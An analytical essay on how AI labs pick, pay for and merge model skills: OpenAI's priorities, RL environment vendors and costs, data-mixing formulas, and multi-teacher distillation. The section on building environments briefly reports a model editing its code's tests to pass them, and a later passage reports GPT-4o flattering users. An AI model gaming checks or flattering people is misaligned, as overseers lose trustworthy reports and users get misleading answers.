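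Sora was part of a wider round of cuts at OpenAI. Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI's Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast* describes a "crusade" by Simo against "side quests". OpenAI also dismantled OpenAI for Science, a group under its former product chief Kevin Weil, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. OpenAI still wanted its models to improve at science. Brockman had recently told Kantrowitz about a physicist who gave OpenAI's model a problem he had been working on for some time and got a solution 12 hours later, and said that such results were a reason to "double down". A lab can close a team devoted to a skill and still expect its main model to get better at it, but this would be much harder if the skill needed its own model.

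### How rivals affect the ranking

Chen says OpenAI doesn't let competitors set its research agenda and doesn't try to catch up with other labs on benchmarks. He told Core Memory that a lab can always release a small update and be ahead for a few weeks or months, but that finding the next major method matters far more.

Coding looks like an exception. When Kantrowitz asked why Anthropic had got ahead with its coding products, Brockman said that OpenAI's models had always done well in programming competitions but had never been exposed to the messy code that real companies have. Around the middle of 2025, OpenAI set up a team to find the gaps, obtain training data, and build environments in which a model could practise ordinary software work, including being interrupted. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had been behind but thinks it has now caught up. Anthropic's success probably influenced the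 decision to set up the team. OpenAI was already working on coding, though, so rivalry seems to have changed how much it invested in coding and which parts it focused on, rather than leading it into a new field.

Competition may also have led OpenAI to do fewer things. According to The Hans India, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo in December 2025, shortly after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI on important benchmarks. He reportedly told them to improve ChatGPT and to pause work on advertising, shopping agents and Pulse, a personal assistant. This account is second-hand, and the paused projects were all products or sources of revenue, so it isn't direct evidence that research lost compute. The pause may not have lasted long. When Brockman spoke to Kantrowitz a few months later, Pulse was a feature of ChatGPT and a personal assistant was one of OpenAI's two top priorities.

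Axios likewise presents the end of Sora as a response to growing competition from Anthropic and Google. This complicates the idea that strong rivals push a lab to pursue many skills, since a lab that is short of compute may respond to them by dropping one field to defend the ones it cares about most. But the shortage alone might have ended Sora, and Brockman put more weight on it than on rivals.

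Tworek thinks competition also narrows the range of methods. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he says that the major labs all optimise the same technology and sell products that most users can't tell apart. He says labs must always look strong to keep their users and justify their spending on chips. He adds that researchers earn so much that they avoid risking their jobs, and that rigid team boundaries hinder work that crosses them. Tworek was leaving to do the kind of research he says labs neglect, so he isn't neutral, but his argument is plausible. Competition could push labs to add skills to their models while making them less willing to try a different kind of model.

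Much less is public about how other labs make these decisions. Anthropic, for example, doesn't disclose how it divides its shared pool of compute. When OpenAI's people discuss rivals, they mostly talk about hiring and results. Chen claims that Meta has about $10 billion a year to spend on recruiting, and that it tried to hire half of his direct reports before it hired anyone else from OpenAI. Tworek says that Google has made many good decisions, and that Anthropic has achieved a great deal in coding despite having less compute and a smaller team. None of this shows whether these labs rank hundreds of projects centrally or leave more to their teams, so OpenAI's procedure may not be typical.

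### What makes a skill cheap or costly to add

Brockman's comparison of video with images suggests that a skill costs much less when the lab's main model can learn it. The lab already has the training software, the engineers and the base model, so it mostly needs new data. The skill also benefits from later improvements to the base model. Brockman said that OpenAI's new pretrained model, code-named Spud, came from about two years of research. He told Kantrowitz that better pretraining makes all the later steps easier, because a stronger model learns faster and makes fewer mistakes during training. Any skill that OpenAI builds on Spud gets this benefit without extra spending, while a separate video model gets much less of it and needs its own large training run.

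A shared model doesn't make every skill easy to improve, because some are hard to grade. Brockman said that OpenAI began with mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer perfectly, and has since been expanding what it can evaluate. For other tasks, a model can score an attempt against written criteria. He considers poems much harder to grade. Chen similarly told Latent Space that two experts can have wildly different opinions of the same piece of creative writing. A language model can write poems without any new architecture, but to improve them with RL, a lab must first decide what counts as a better poem.

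Some of the work on one skill can help with others. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, contains what Brockman calls a harness, the software that gives a model information and tools and runs it step by step. The same harness can work with spreadsheets and text documents. OpenAI was merging several slightly different versions into one, and could then add a small plug-in for finance or law. The first office skill therefore has to wait for a good harness, but later ones need much less new software. Codex also saves work in evaluation, where Chen said one person using it can now put together a high-quality test very quickly.

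A skill that took little compute to develop can still need a lot once people use it. Image generation shares its technology with the GPT models, yet each picture takes up chip time that OpenAI could have used for research. Brockman expects the shortage to continue. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he says that roughly 10 to 20 million people use AI agents, while about a billion use ChatGPT, and OpenAI has yet to bring its agents' full abilities to those ChatGPT users. If even a tenth of them took up agents, the number of agent users would grow at least fivefold, and serving them would compete with the next round of research projects for compute.

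Testing continual learning may also take a lot of compute because, if it needs a different way of training, a researcher can't test it just by adding tasks to an RL run that OpenAI is doing anyway. The test may also have to be fairly large to show whether the idea works. In that case, a lab that gives every unusual project a little compute may learn almost nothing from any of them. This is an argument for giving a few projects enough compute, as Chen says OpenAI now does, but a project just below the cutoff may then never produce the evidence that would move it up.

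## How does a lab pay for a particular skill?

Once its leaders approve work on a skill, a lab needs tasks, software and graders to train the model. Labs build some of these themselves and buy much of the rest from specialised vendors. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a November 2026 article on American vendors that sell to Chinese labs, uses making PowerPoint slides as an example of a skill for which a lab might buy these materials.

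### From an order to a training run

The lab first asks a vendor for a clone of PowerPoint. Engineers write it so that the model can practise in many identical copies at once and start afresh after every attempt. Clones vary a lot in quality. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, frontier labs and newer, smaller labs for a study that Epoch AI published. A lab researcher told them that many vendors let AI write imitations of websites that are too buggy to be useful for training.

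Experts then write the tasks. A task might be to summarize a quarterly report in ten slides, with the report and the company's slide template attached. Hundreds of tasks can use the same clone of an office program. According to one founder, task writers need knowledge of their field and skill at instructing models more than they need a background in machine learning.

A program can check that the finished file opens and has ten slides, but it can't easily measure whether the slides are clear. To score clarity, the vendor may hire management consultants and professional designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an attempt. Another model can then apply the rubric to every deck.

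The builders also need to know how hard each task is. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 attempts, the size used in Chi and colleagues' training, has about a 28% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of containing a success to learn from. The chance rises to 73% with 64 attempts and 92% with 128, so hard tasks take more compute. If a model never succeeds, the task may be impossible. To rule that out, a second expert has to solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

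Then the builders look for ways the model could cheat. Interviewees consistently named reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task, as a top concern. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the tests for its code instead of fixing the code. A slide-making model might put a pointless chart on every page if the rubric gives points for charts. The builders would then have to rewrite the rubric and test it again, which one founder said takes "many many iterations".

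The lab can then train the model on the tasks with RL, or collect successful decks and train on them as worked examples. One founder said that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer worked examples because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Either way, the lab still has to combine the new skill with everything else its model can do.

### What tasks and environments cost

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product, such as the messaging app Slack, at about $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter.

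Expert pay helps explain these prices. Former bankers in OpenAI's Mercury project earned $150 an hour, according to El Chmouri. The Chinese journalist 茄子 (2026), drawing on an account of Mercor's finances, reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* that Mercor, one of the largest vendors, pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. If a vendor with the same split paid $150 an hour, a $2,000 task would cover about nine hours of an expert's time and a $200 task less than one, including writing, reviews and corrections. A full forecast for a corporate restructuring is therefore likely to be near the top of the usual price range or above it.

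The price also depends on who else may use the task. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Without exclusivity, a vendor can sell the same product to several labs at almost no extra cost, and it has a reason to sell quickly because a task loses value as models improve. The premium therefore partly compensates the vendor for lost sales. Labs can avoid the vendor's margin and the risk of a leak by building environments themselves, and one founder had seen "substantially more in-housing" recently.

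### Bankers, doctors and lawyers

Reports that OpenAI uses former bankers are well supported, though it probably didn't hire them directly. El Chmouri's account for Bloomberg relies on internal documents and a person familiar with Mercury. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company works with experts in various fields and that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay them. Applicants for Mercury had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, then took one test on financial statements and another on building financial models. The group included former employees of JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, as well as current business school students.

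A project like Mercury needn't cost much. If 100 people each submitted one forecast a week for a year and spent ten hours on each, they would produce 5,200 forecasts and earn $7.8 million. The ten hours are a guess, and the supplier's margin, the software and the training would add to the total. But the experts' pay would be small for a company that spends tens of billions on compute.

Mercor's other contractors include doctors, lawyers, writers and researchers with doctorates. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has more than five million experts in its network. Their rates vary a lot. About 20% of contractors at Labelbox, another supplier, earn more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% earn more than $120, the news site ForkLog reported. The Mercury bankers were therefore among the more expensive experts.

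Vendors' revenues have grown quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of this, or roughly $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. In November, Foody said that Mercor had made $250 million in gross sales in its latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. His figure of $3 billion in annualised revenue is that month's sales multiplied by twelve, not a full year's revenue.

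Handshake passed $1 billion in annualised revenue earlier in 2026, and Micro1 had reached $500 million by August, according to a TechCrunch report that Inc. Russia summarised. *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025) puts Surge AI's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion, which is probably out of date. Turing, another established data supplier, has also started selling RL environments.

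These companies sell expert feedback and tests as well as environments, so we can't tell from their revenue how much labs spend on environments alone. Fleet, a startup that specialises in environments, is a better guide to that market's growth. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 million to more than $60 million within about a year, according to a person who spoke to The Information.

### The $1 billion report

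In September 2025, The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI 'Co-Workers'* described how labs were teaching models to use Salesforce's customer database, Zendesk's support software and Cerner's health records apps. According to Barber and Denain, The Information also reported that month that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

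It isn't clear from Anthropic's accounts whether it spent more or less than it discussed. Anthropic is one of Mercor's main customers, along with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but its share of Mercor's revenue isn't known, and it also builds environments itself. The vendors' combined revenue suggests that labs now spend several billion dollars a year on outside experts, data and environments. Anthropic could therefore plausibly have spent $1 billion on environments, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

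OpenAI reportedly had plans of a similar size. ForkLog, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. Even these sums are much smaller than the labs' compute bills. Anthropic spent almost nine times the reported $1 billion on compute in the first half of 2026.

### How many skills would $1 billion buy?

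Chi and colleagues had about 6,000 tasks for spreadsheets. If every skill needs that many, the reported prices give the following numbers:

| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Skills, at 6,000 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5,000,000 | 833 |
| $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 167 |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | 83 |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | 8 |

The largest cost missing from the table is probably compute. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 of compute per task during RL. A $1,000 task would then cost $3,400 in total, and $1 billion would pay for about 294,000 tasks, or 49 skills. The estimate also makes the first row of the table implausible, because training on five million tasks would take $12 billion of compute, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in the first half of 2026. But Mechanize focuses on a few high-quality environments, so it has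 an interest in showing that labs waste compute on cheap tasks.

The clones would add less. If each skill needed five of them at $20,000 to $300,000 each, the clones for 167 skills would cost $17 million to $250 million. Exclusivity could make a bigger difference. If the usual prices are for non-exclusive tasks, the same budget would cover only 33 to 42 skills with exclusive rights, instead of 167, even before counting compute. The lab also has to pay its own staff, replace faulty tasks and buy harder ones as the model improves. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the base model, without which the tasks would be of little use.

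The figure of 6,000 tasks is rather arbitrary. Chi and colleagues' small model still failed most of its test tasks after training, and a lab that wants to lead the field might need ten times as many. But Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions for one RL stage of its Qwen3 models, and those covered many subjects. Patel and AJ point out that finding suitable questions took a lot of compute. Training on some tasks will also improve more than one skill.

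Depending on the assumptions, $1 billion could buy fewer than ten skills or several hundred. An estimate in the dozens seems reasonable for office work of ordinary difficulty. This supports the idea that a lab with a large budget can afford to train many skills, but only those it can turn into tasks with a workable grader.

### Why some skills are cheaper to train

Mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers, came first, according to Barber and Denain. The AI researcher Jason Wei has proposed "verifier's law": the easier it is to check a solution to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argues that a task suits this kind of training if the model can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one.

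The cost of human grading shows why the last condition matters. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, relies on experts who compare a model's work with a person's. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Chi and colleagues' spreadsheet training produced about 61,000 attempts with roughly $320 of compute. Paying an expert $150 an hour to spend an hour grading each attempt would have cost about $9 million.

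Model judges are much cheaper than human experts. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for its health benchmark, HealthBench, so that a model could apply them to any number of answers. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The researchers still don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

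A grader that is good enough for a test may not be good enough for training, because RL rewards a model for finding the grader's mistakes. GPT-4o flattered users too much, which Patel and AJ blame partly on RL on users' preferences. Users presumably liked many of the flattering answers, so the grader worked as intended, but the model still learned something OpenAI didn't want. Even in coding, a solution can pass every test and still be badly designed.

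Computer use shows why automatic grading isn't enough. It is easy to check whether a model ordered the right product from an online shop, yet models have improved more slowly at such tasks than at coding. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that this is because a skill must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same task in parallel. This is much the same as Karpathy's first two conditions. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a program's code, but Amazon will block them if they all try its checkout. Labs therefore need clones of such sites, which currently take a lot of labour to build. Clones may become cheap once AI can write them well, but nobody can clone an election or a court case and replay it a thousand times.

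Ordinary office work has a related problem. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to start a company that sells training data, says in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that most work depends heavily on context. Even if a lab records an expert doing a job well, it may not be able to tell whether a different approach would have worked. Ho expects labs to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the years ahead, though he would benefit if they did.

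Longer tasks cost more because experts need more time to write and check them, each round of training takes longer, and the simulated software has to run for hours without crashing. Interviewees still saw growing demand for long tasks, such as ones that involve several programs and end with a submitted document. These tasks are closer to the work that customers would pay for.

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried about contractors who use a language model to do their work. A skill may therefore be expensive because few people can reliably judge its tasks, even if many people have the skill.

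Labs may also stop buying a type of task even if it is cheap. Mathematics problems need no simulated software and are easy to produce, but one interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. A founder said that training on them doesn't improve other skills as much. Coding remains a major source of demand, and demand is growing for enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. The founder who expected enterprise workflows to grow fastest said that labs care about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Founders who sell environments may be too optimistic about demand, but The Information's report of purchases of office software clones fits this account.

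According to Çelebi, Karpathy has invested in Prime Intellect, which runs a marketplace for environments, and wrote that he was optimistic about environments but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically". If researchers find a method that lets models learn more from each attempt, skills that are now expensive to train could become much cheaper.

### Occupational benchmarks as lists of what to train

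Benchmarks of professional work can help a lab decide which office skills to buy. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of America's GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, who include software developers, lawyers, nurses, concierges and private detectives, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

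Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, based on their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours to complete, and it went through five human reviews. The 1,320 tasks are enough for a test but probably too few for training. A lab that wanted 6,000 tasks per occupation would need 264,000, which would cost $264 million at $1,000 each.

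OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 further to see whether its GDPval results would improve, and they did. The vendor Snorkel AI offers a dataset called GDPval+, with harder and more interactive tasks. Foody notes that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet tested models. He is describing his own potential market, but a lab could use the same list to look for gaps.

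A benchmark can also show which part of a skill is weak. GPT-5 lost to human experts mainly because of formatting, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues reduced this to 64%, largely with a prompt that told the model to convert its slides to images and inspect them. Along with other prompt changes, this raised the model's win rate against experts by five percentage points. A lab that had first bought a PowerPoint clone from a vendor would have paid for some improvement that it could have gotten from a prompt almost for free.

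GDPval doesn't cover everything labs pay for. It leaves out tasks that require proprietary software or communication with other people, yet labs buy clones of Salesforce and Slack to train models on that kind of software. Ranking occupations by total pay also ignores how much it costs to train models in the skills each occupation needs. It is unclear how much lists like GDPval's influence what labs buy. Bloomberg reported on the Mercury bankers a month after OpenAI published GDPval, which includes financial analysts, but OpenAI would have known without the benchmark that investment banking pays well.

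## How are many separately trained skills put into one model?

A lab that has bought training tasks for making slides, fixing code and searching the web usually wants one model that can do all three. But the skills share the same weights, so training on code can make the model worse at writing. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this the "see-saw" effect. The skills also compete for compute. A lab faces both problems in pretraining, when it chooses the text, and again in post-training, when it works on particular skills.

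### Choosing the mixture for pretraining

For a given amount of pretraining text, a larger share of code means a smaller share of something else. Most labs have set these shares by rules of thumb. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a formula that predicts the effect of a mixture before an expensive run. For a fixed model size and amount of text, this one worked well:

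Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ · rⱼ)

Lᵢ is the loss on domain i, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text from that domain, so lower is better. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- rⱼ is the share of domain j in the training text. All the shares add up to 1.
- cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove.
- kᵢ sets the size of the part that the mixture can change.
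- tᵢⱼ is the effect of training on domain j on the loss in domain i. A negative value means that j helps with i, a positive value means that it hurts, and zero means that the two are unrelated.

Suppose a lab trains only on code and prose, and fits these two equations (the numbers are invented):

loss on code = 1 + exp(−2 · share of code)

loss on prose = 2 + exp(0.5 · share of code − 1 · share of prose)

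In this example prose has no effect on code, but code hurts prose a little.

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.61 | 2.54 | 2.07 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 2.78 | 2.07 |
| 75% | 1.22 | 3.13 | 2.18 |

Going from 25% to 50% code raises the loss on prose by 0.24. If code did no harm to prose (0 instead of 0.5 in the formula), the loss would still rise by 0.13 because the model sees less prose. The average loss is lowest at about 37% code. If the lab cares twice as much about code as about prose, the best share rises to about 57%. The lab therefore has to decide how much each skill matters before it can use the formula to find the best mixture.

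In a test with code, books and web pages, Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error for code was about 0.04, compared with 0.88 for always guessing the middle of the range. In another experiment with five domains, most had little effect on one another, with exceptions such as dialogue, which helped with internet text, and symbolic data, which hurt prose.

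They then used models with 70 to 410 million parameters to choose a mixture for a one-billion-parameter model, which did as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture. This saved a lot of training, but the experiment was tiny by current standards. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1,600 times as many parameters as the one-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek trained it on 330 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

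Much of the later work is about this difference in scale. Ye and colleagues fitted separate formulas for model size and training length, and noted that the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) combines model size, amount of data and mixture in a single formula. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports better benchmark results than earlier methods on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active at a time. Another approach changes the mixture during training. In *Aioli* (2024), Chen, Hu and colleagues found that existing methods misestimated how domains affect one another, so they repeatedly re-estimated these effects and adjusted the shares.

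*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a theory of why domains compete. It assumes that all domains share basics such as grammar, logic and arithmetic, while rare specialised skills mostly belong to one domain. In this theory, a model can learn only a limited number of skills and learns the most frequent ones first, so the data mixture determines which rare skills it learns. A formula based on the theory fitted the measured losses better than earlier formulas, with fewer parameters.

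Xiaomi's results are consistent with the idea that a model has limited room for what it learns. The base model of its MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, less than a third as many as the base model of Kimi K2, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Xiaomi's model did slightly better at fixing software bugs (30.8% against 28.2%) but much worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (20.6% against 35.3%), which Xiaomi blames on its smaller number of parameters.

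A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better skills. *BiMix* (2024), which proposes a rival formula, tested the mixture from *Data Mixing Laws* on a billion-parameter model. The model learned text prediction faster than with the default mixture, but did no better on practical tasks. A lab that wants a particular skill will therefore usually need post-training as well.

### DeepSeek's specialists

DeepSeek has used specialist models to teach general ones for some time. A specialist is a copy of a model that a lab trains further on one domain. In 2024, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek passed reasoning skills from one of its R1 reasoning models to its general model V3. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) described a much broader programme with six specialised domains:

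- mathematics
- programming
- general logical reasoning
- general agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps
- agentic coding
- agentic search

DeepSeek also covered writing and general question answering. Every specialist started from the same base model and went through large-scale RL in its own domain. DeepSeek then trained the final model on worked examples that the specialists produced. This model was only slightly worse than the specialists in their own domains, and a further stage of RL closed the gap. That stage mixed reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences in a single run, because a model that trains on one domain after another tends to forget the earlier ones.

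DeepSeek gives the number of agentic tasks it used for RL:

| Kind of task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 |
| Fixing software issues | 24,667 |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 |

The total is 85,267, which DeepSeek summarises as "over 1,800 distinct environments and 85,000 complex prompts". The 1,827 environments belong only to the 4,417 general tasks, though the summary suggests that all the prompts share them. DeepSeek built tens of thousands more environments for software issues alone. The table leaves out ordinary mathematics and writing, so it can't show how DeepSeek divided its effort among all the domains.

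DeepSeek's spending on RL for V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. It gives the same figure for post-training as a whole, so the percentage is only approximate. Presumably it is relative to the full cost of pretraining, since V3.2 continued from an earlier model with fewer than a trillion additional tokens, and 10% of the cost of that additional training would be modest. The figure is one total for all the skills. DeepSeek considers low spending on post-training one reason open models lag behind closed ones on hard tasks.

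DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, with RL on reasoning alone. It scored 88.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 83.3% for the general model, and 96.0% compared with 93.1% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Speciale could also write much longer answers. It averaged about 27,000 tokens on the programming problems, while the general model averaged 16,000, so the scores don't show how much of the difference comes from narrower training and how much from longer reasoning.

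### Learning from several teachers

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed RL stage used in DeepSeek's previous generation. More than ten specialist models teach one student model. The student attempts a task, and the specialist for that domain then evaluates every token of the attempt.

With V3.2, the final model first learned from the specialists' finished answers. A model trained this way may do badly after it makes a mistake, because a good teacher's answers seldom contain such mistakes. If the model writes the attempts itself, the teacher's feedback can cover the situations the model actually gets into.

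DeepSeek trains the student to minimise this quantity:

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(S ‖ Tᵢ)

S is the student, Tᵢ is teacher i, and wᵢ is the weight of that teacher, which usually depends on how important its domain is. The term KL(S ‖ T) is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's choices are from the teacher's. For a single next token it is:

KL(S ‖ T) = Σ S(y) · log(S(y) ÷ T(y))

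The sum runs over every possible token y. S(y) and T(y) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The student gives A 60% and B 40%, and the teacher gives A 90% and B 10%. The divergence is 0.6 · log(0.6 ÷ 0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. Training reduces the divergence by raising the student's probability for A and lowering it for B, and the divergence reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

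The divergence is "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability. It penalizes the student heavily for producing tokens the teacher would almost never produce, and less for leaving out some of the teacher's alternatives, so the student tends to concentrate on the teacher's most likely tokens. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that this reduces interference between domains. *Micius-Flash* (2026), however, describes a four-teacher model that uses the forward version, which weights tokens by the teacher's probability.

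In joint RL, one model practises tasks from all the domains in the same run. A coding attempt with thousands of tokens may get only one score at the end. In distillation, a teacher gives feedback on each token, so the student can learn from far fewer attempts, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). Joint RL also has to reconcile updates that may pull the weights in different directions. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason its developers chose distillation for a very small model.

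Separate training also lets a lab use different settings for each domain. One such setting is the strength of the penalty that RL often includes to keep the model close to its starting point. With V3.2, DeepSeek found that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none, while other domains need different strengths.

A lab that distills specialist models into one still has to run RL in every domain, then generate the student's attempts and score them with the teacher models. Distillation therefore probably saves less compute than the efficiency of the last stage suggests. Its main advantage may be that the lab can tune each domain separately.

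Labs also disagree about how detailed the feedback should be. One method saves computation by using only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose. DeepSeek considers this too noisy and often unstable, so it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens, more than 100,000 at each position. *Motif 3* (2026), which had seven specialists, used the single-token method even though it could have compared all the probabilities. *MOPD* (2026), a paper on multi-teacher distillation, found that the single-token method did about as well as one that uses several of the most likely tokens.

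Xiaomi combined distillation with RL for MiMo-V2-Flash, adding the grader's score to the teacher's feedback by default. Training a student only to imitate its teachers does little to make it better than they are, but a grader can reward it for outperforming them. For Motif 3, the developers switched the graders off during distillation, so the student learned only from the teachers.

### Gains and losses from combining skills

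Xiaomi compared MiMo-V2-Flash before and after distillation with the best teacher for each benchmark. These are eight of its twelve results:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
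| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student matched or beat the best teacher on eight of the twelve benchmarks, including both mathematics competitions, though many of the differences are below one point and may be noise. It gained 5.6 of the 6.4 points that separated it from its teacher on SWE-Bench Verified, but less than a third of the difference on web search. Xiaomi's own web search figures don't support its claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains".

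Creative writing is the clearest case of a skill getting worse. The best teacher for it was the student's own earlier version rather than a specialist, yet the student still lost 3.9 points on it while improving elsewhere. Labs have tried to prevent such losses by keeping a frozen copy of the student among the teachers. Nvidia did this with Nemotron 3 Ultra for areas that no specialist covered, according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026). *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in Xiaomi's later model MiMo-V2.5.

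Xiaomi's table shows how well distillation worked, but not whether joint RL would have worked better. *MOPD* directly compares multi-teacher distillation with four alternatives on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters: RL on a mixture of domains, RL on one domain after another, training on the teachers' answers, and merging the specialists' weights. Multi-teacher distillation scored 5.5 points higher than the next best method on a normalised scale, and closed 91–95% of the gap between the student and its teachers in every domain.

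This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from the people who proposed it, and the result may depend on how carefully they tuned the alternatives. Using data from a related project, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that ordinary training on worked examples could match on-policy distillation after better tuning and filtering out bad answers. A lab could therefore get similar results with a simpler method, at least in some cases.

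Skills don't always interfere with each other. *ROSS* (2026) tested what happened to other skills when a model trained further on a single domain. After training on code, the model scored 1.77 points lower on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition but 1.61 points higher on AIME 2026. Either result alone could have suggested that code training has a clear effect on mathematics. Training on mathematics improved all the other skills tested. Labs therefore have to measure interference for each pair of domains, and small changes on one benchmark are weak evidence of it.

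### Do closed labs use the same methods?

DeepSeek and Xiaomi release their models' weights and describe their training in some detail. Their reports show what is possible but aren't direct evidence of how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google combine skills.

Closed labs almost certainly face the same basic problem, since their general models must also fit many skills into shared weights. They can read the open reports and adopt any method that works. Tworek's remark that the major labs all optimise the same technology also suggests their methods have something in common.

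The exact method is much less certain. DeepSeek itself switched from mixed RL to multi-teacher distillation between generations. A closed lab with more compute might prefer one very large joint run, or use specialists for some domains and joint RL for the rest. It could also have a better, unpublished method. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports results similar to GPT-5's on reasoning tasks, so specialists are one way to reach that level, but OpenAI may have used another.

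Closed labs probably put a lot of work into balancing skills. I am much less confident that they train a separate specialist for each one.

### Separate teams, one model

Training specialist models separately makes it easier to divide the work among teams. One team can work on mathematics and another on web search, each with its own tasks, graders and training settings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple version with two specialists, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The developers could train and test each specialist before combining the two. If one team's specialist turns out badly, the lab can leave it out without repeating the other teams' work.

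The number of specialists is a poor measure of how broad a model is. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes five, but three of them cover the closely related skills of software engineering, terminal use and web coding. For V4, DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, so its ten or more teachers don't necessarily represent ten different skills.

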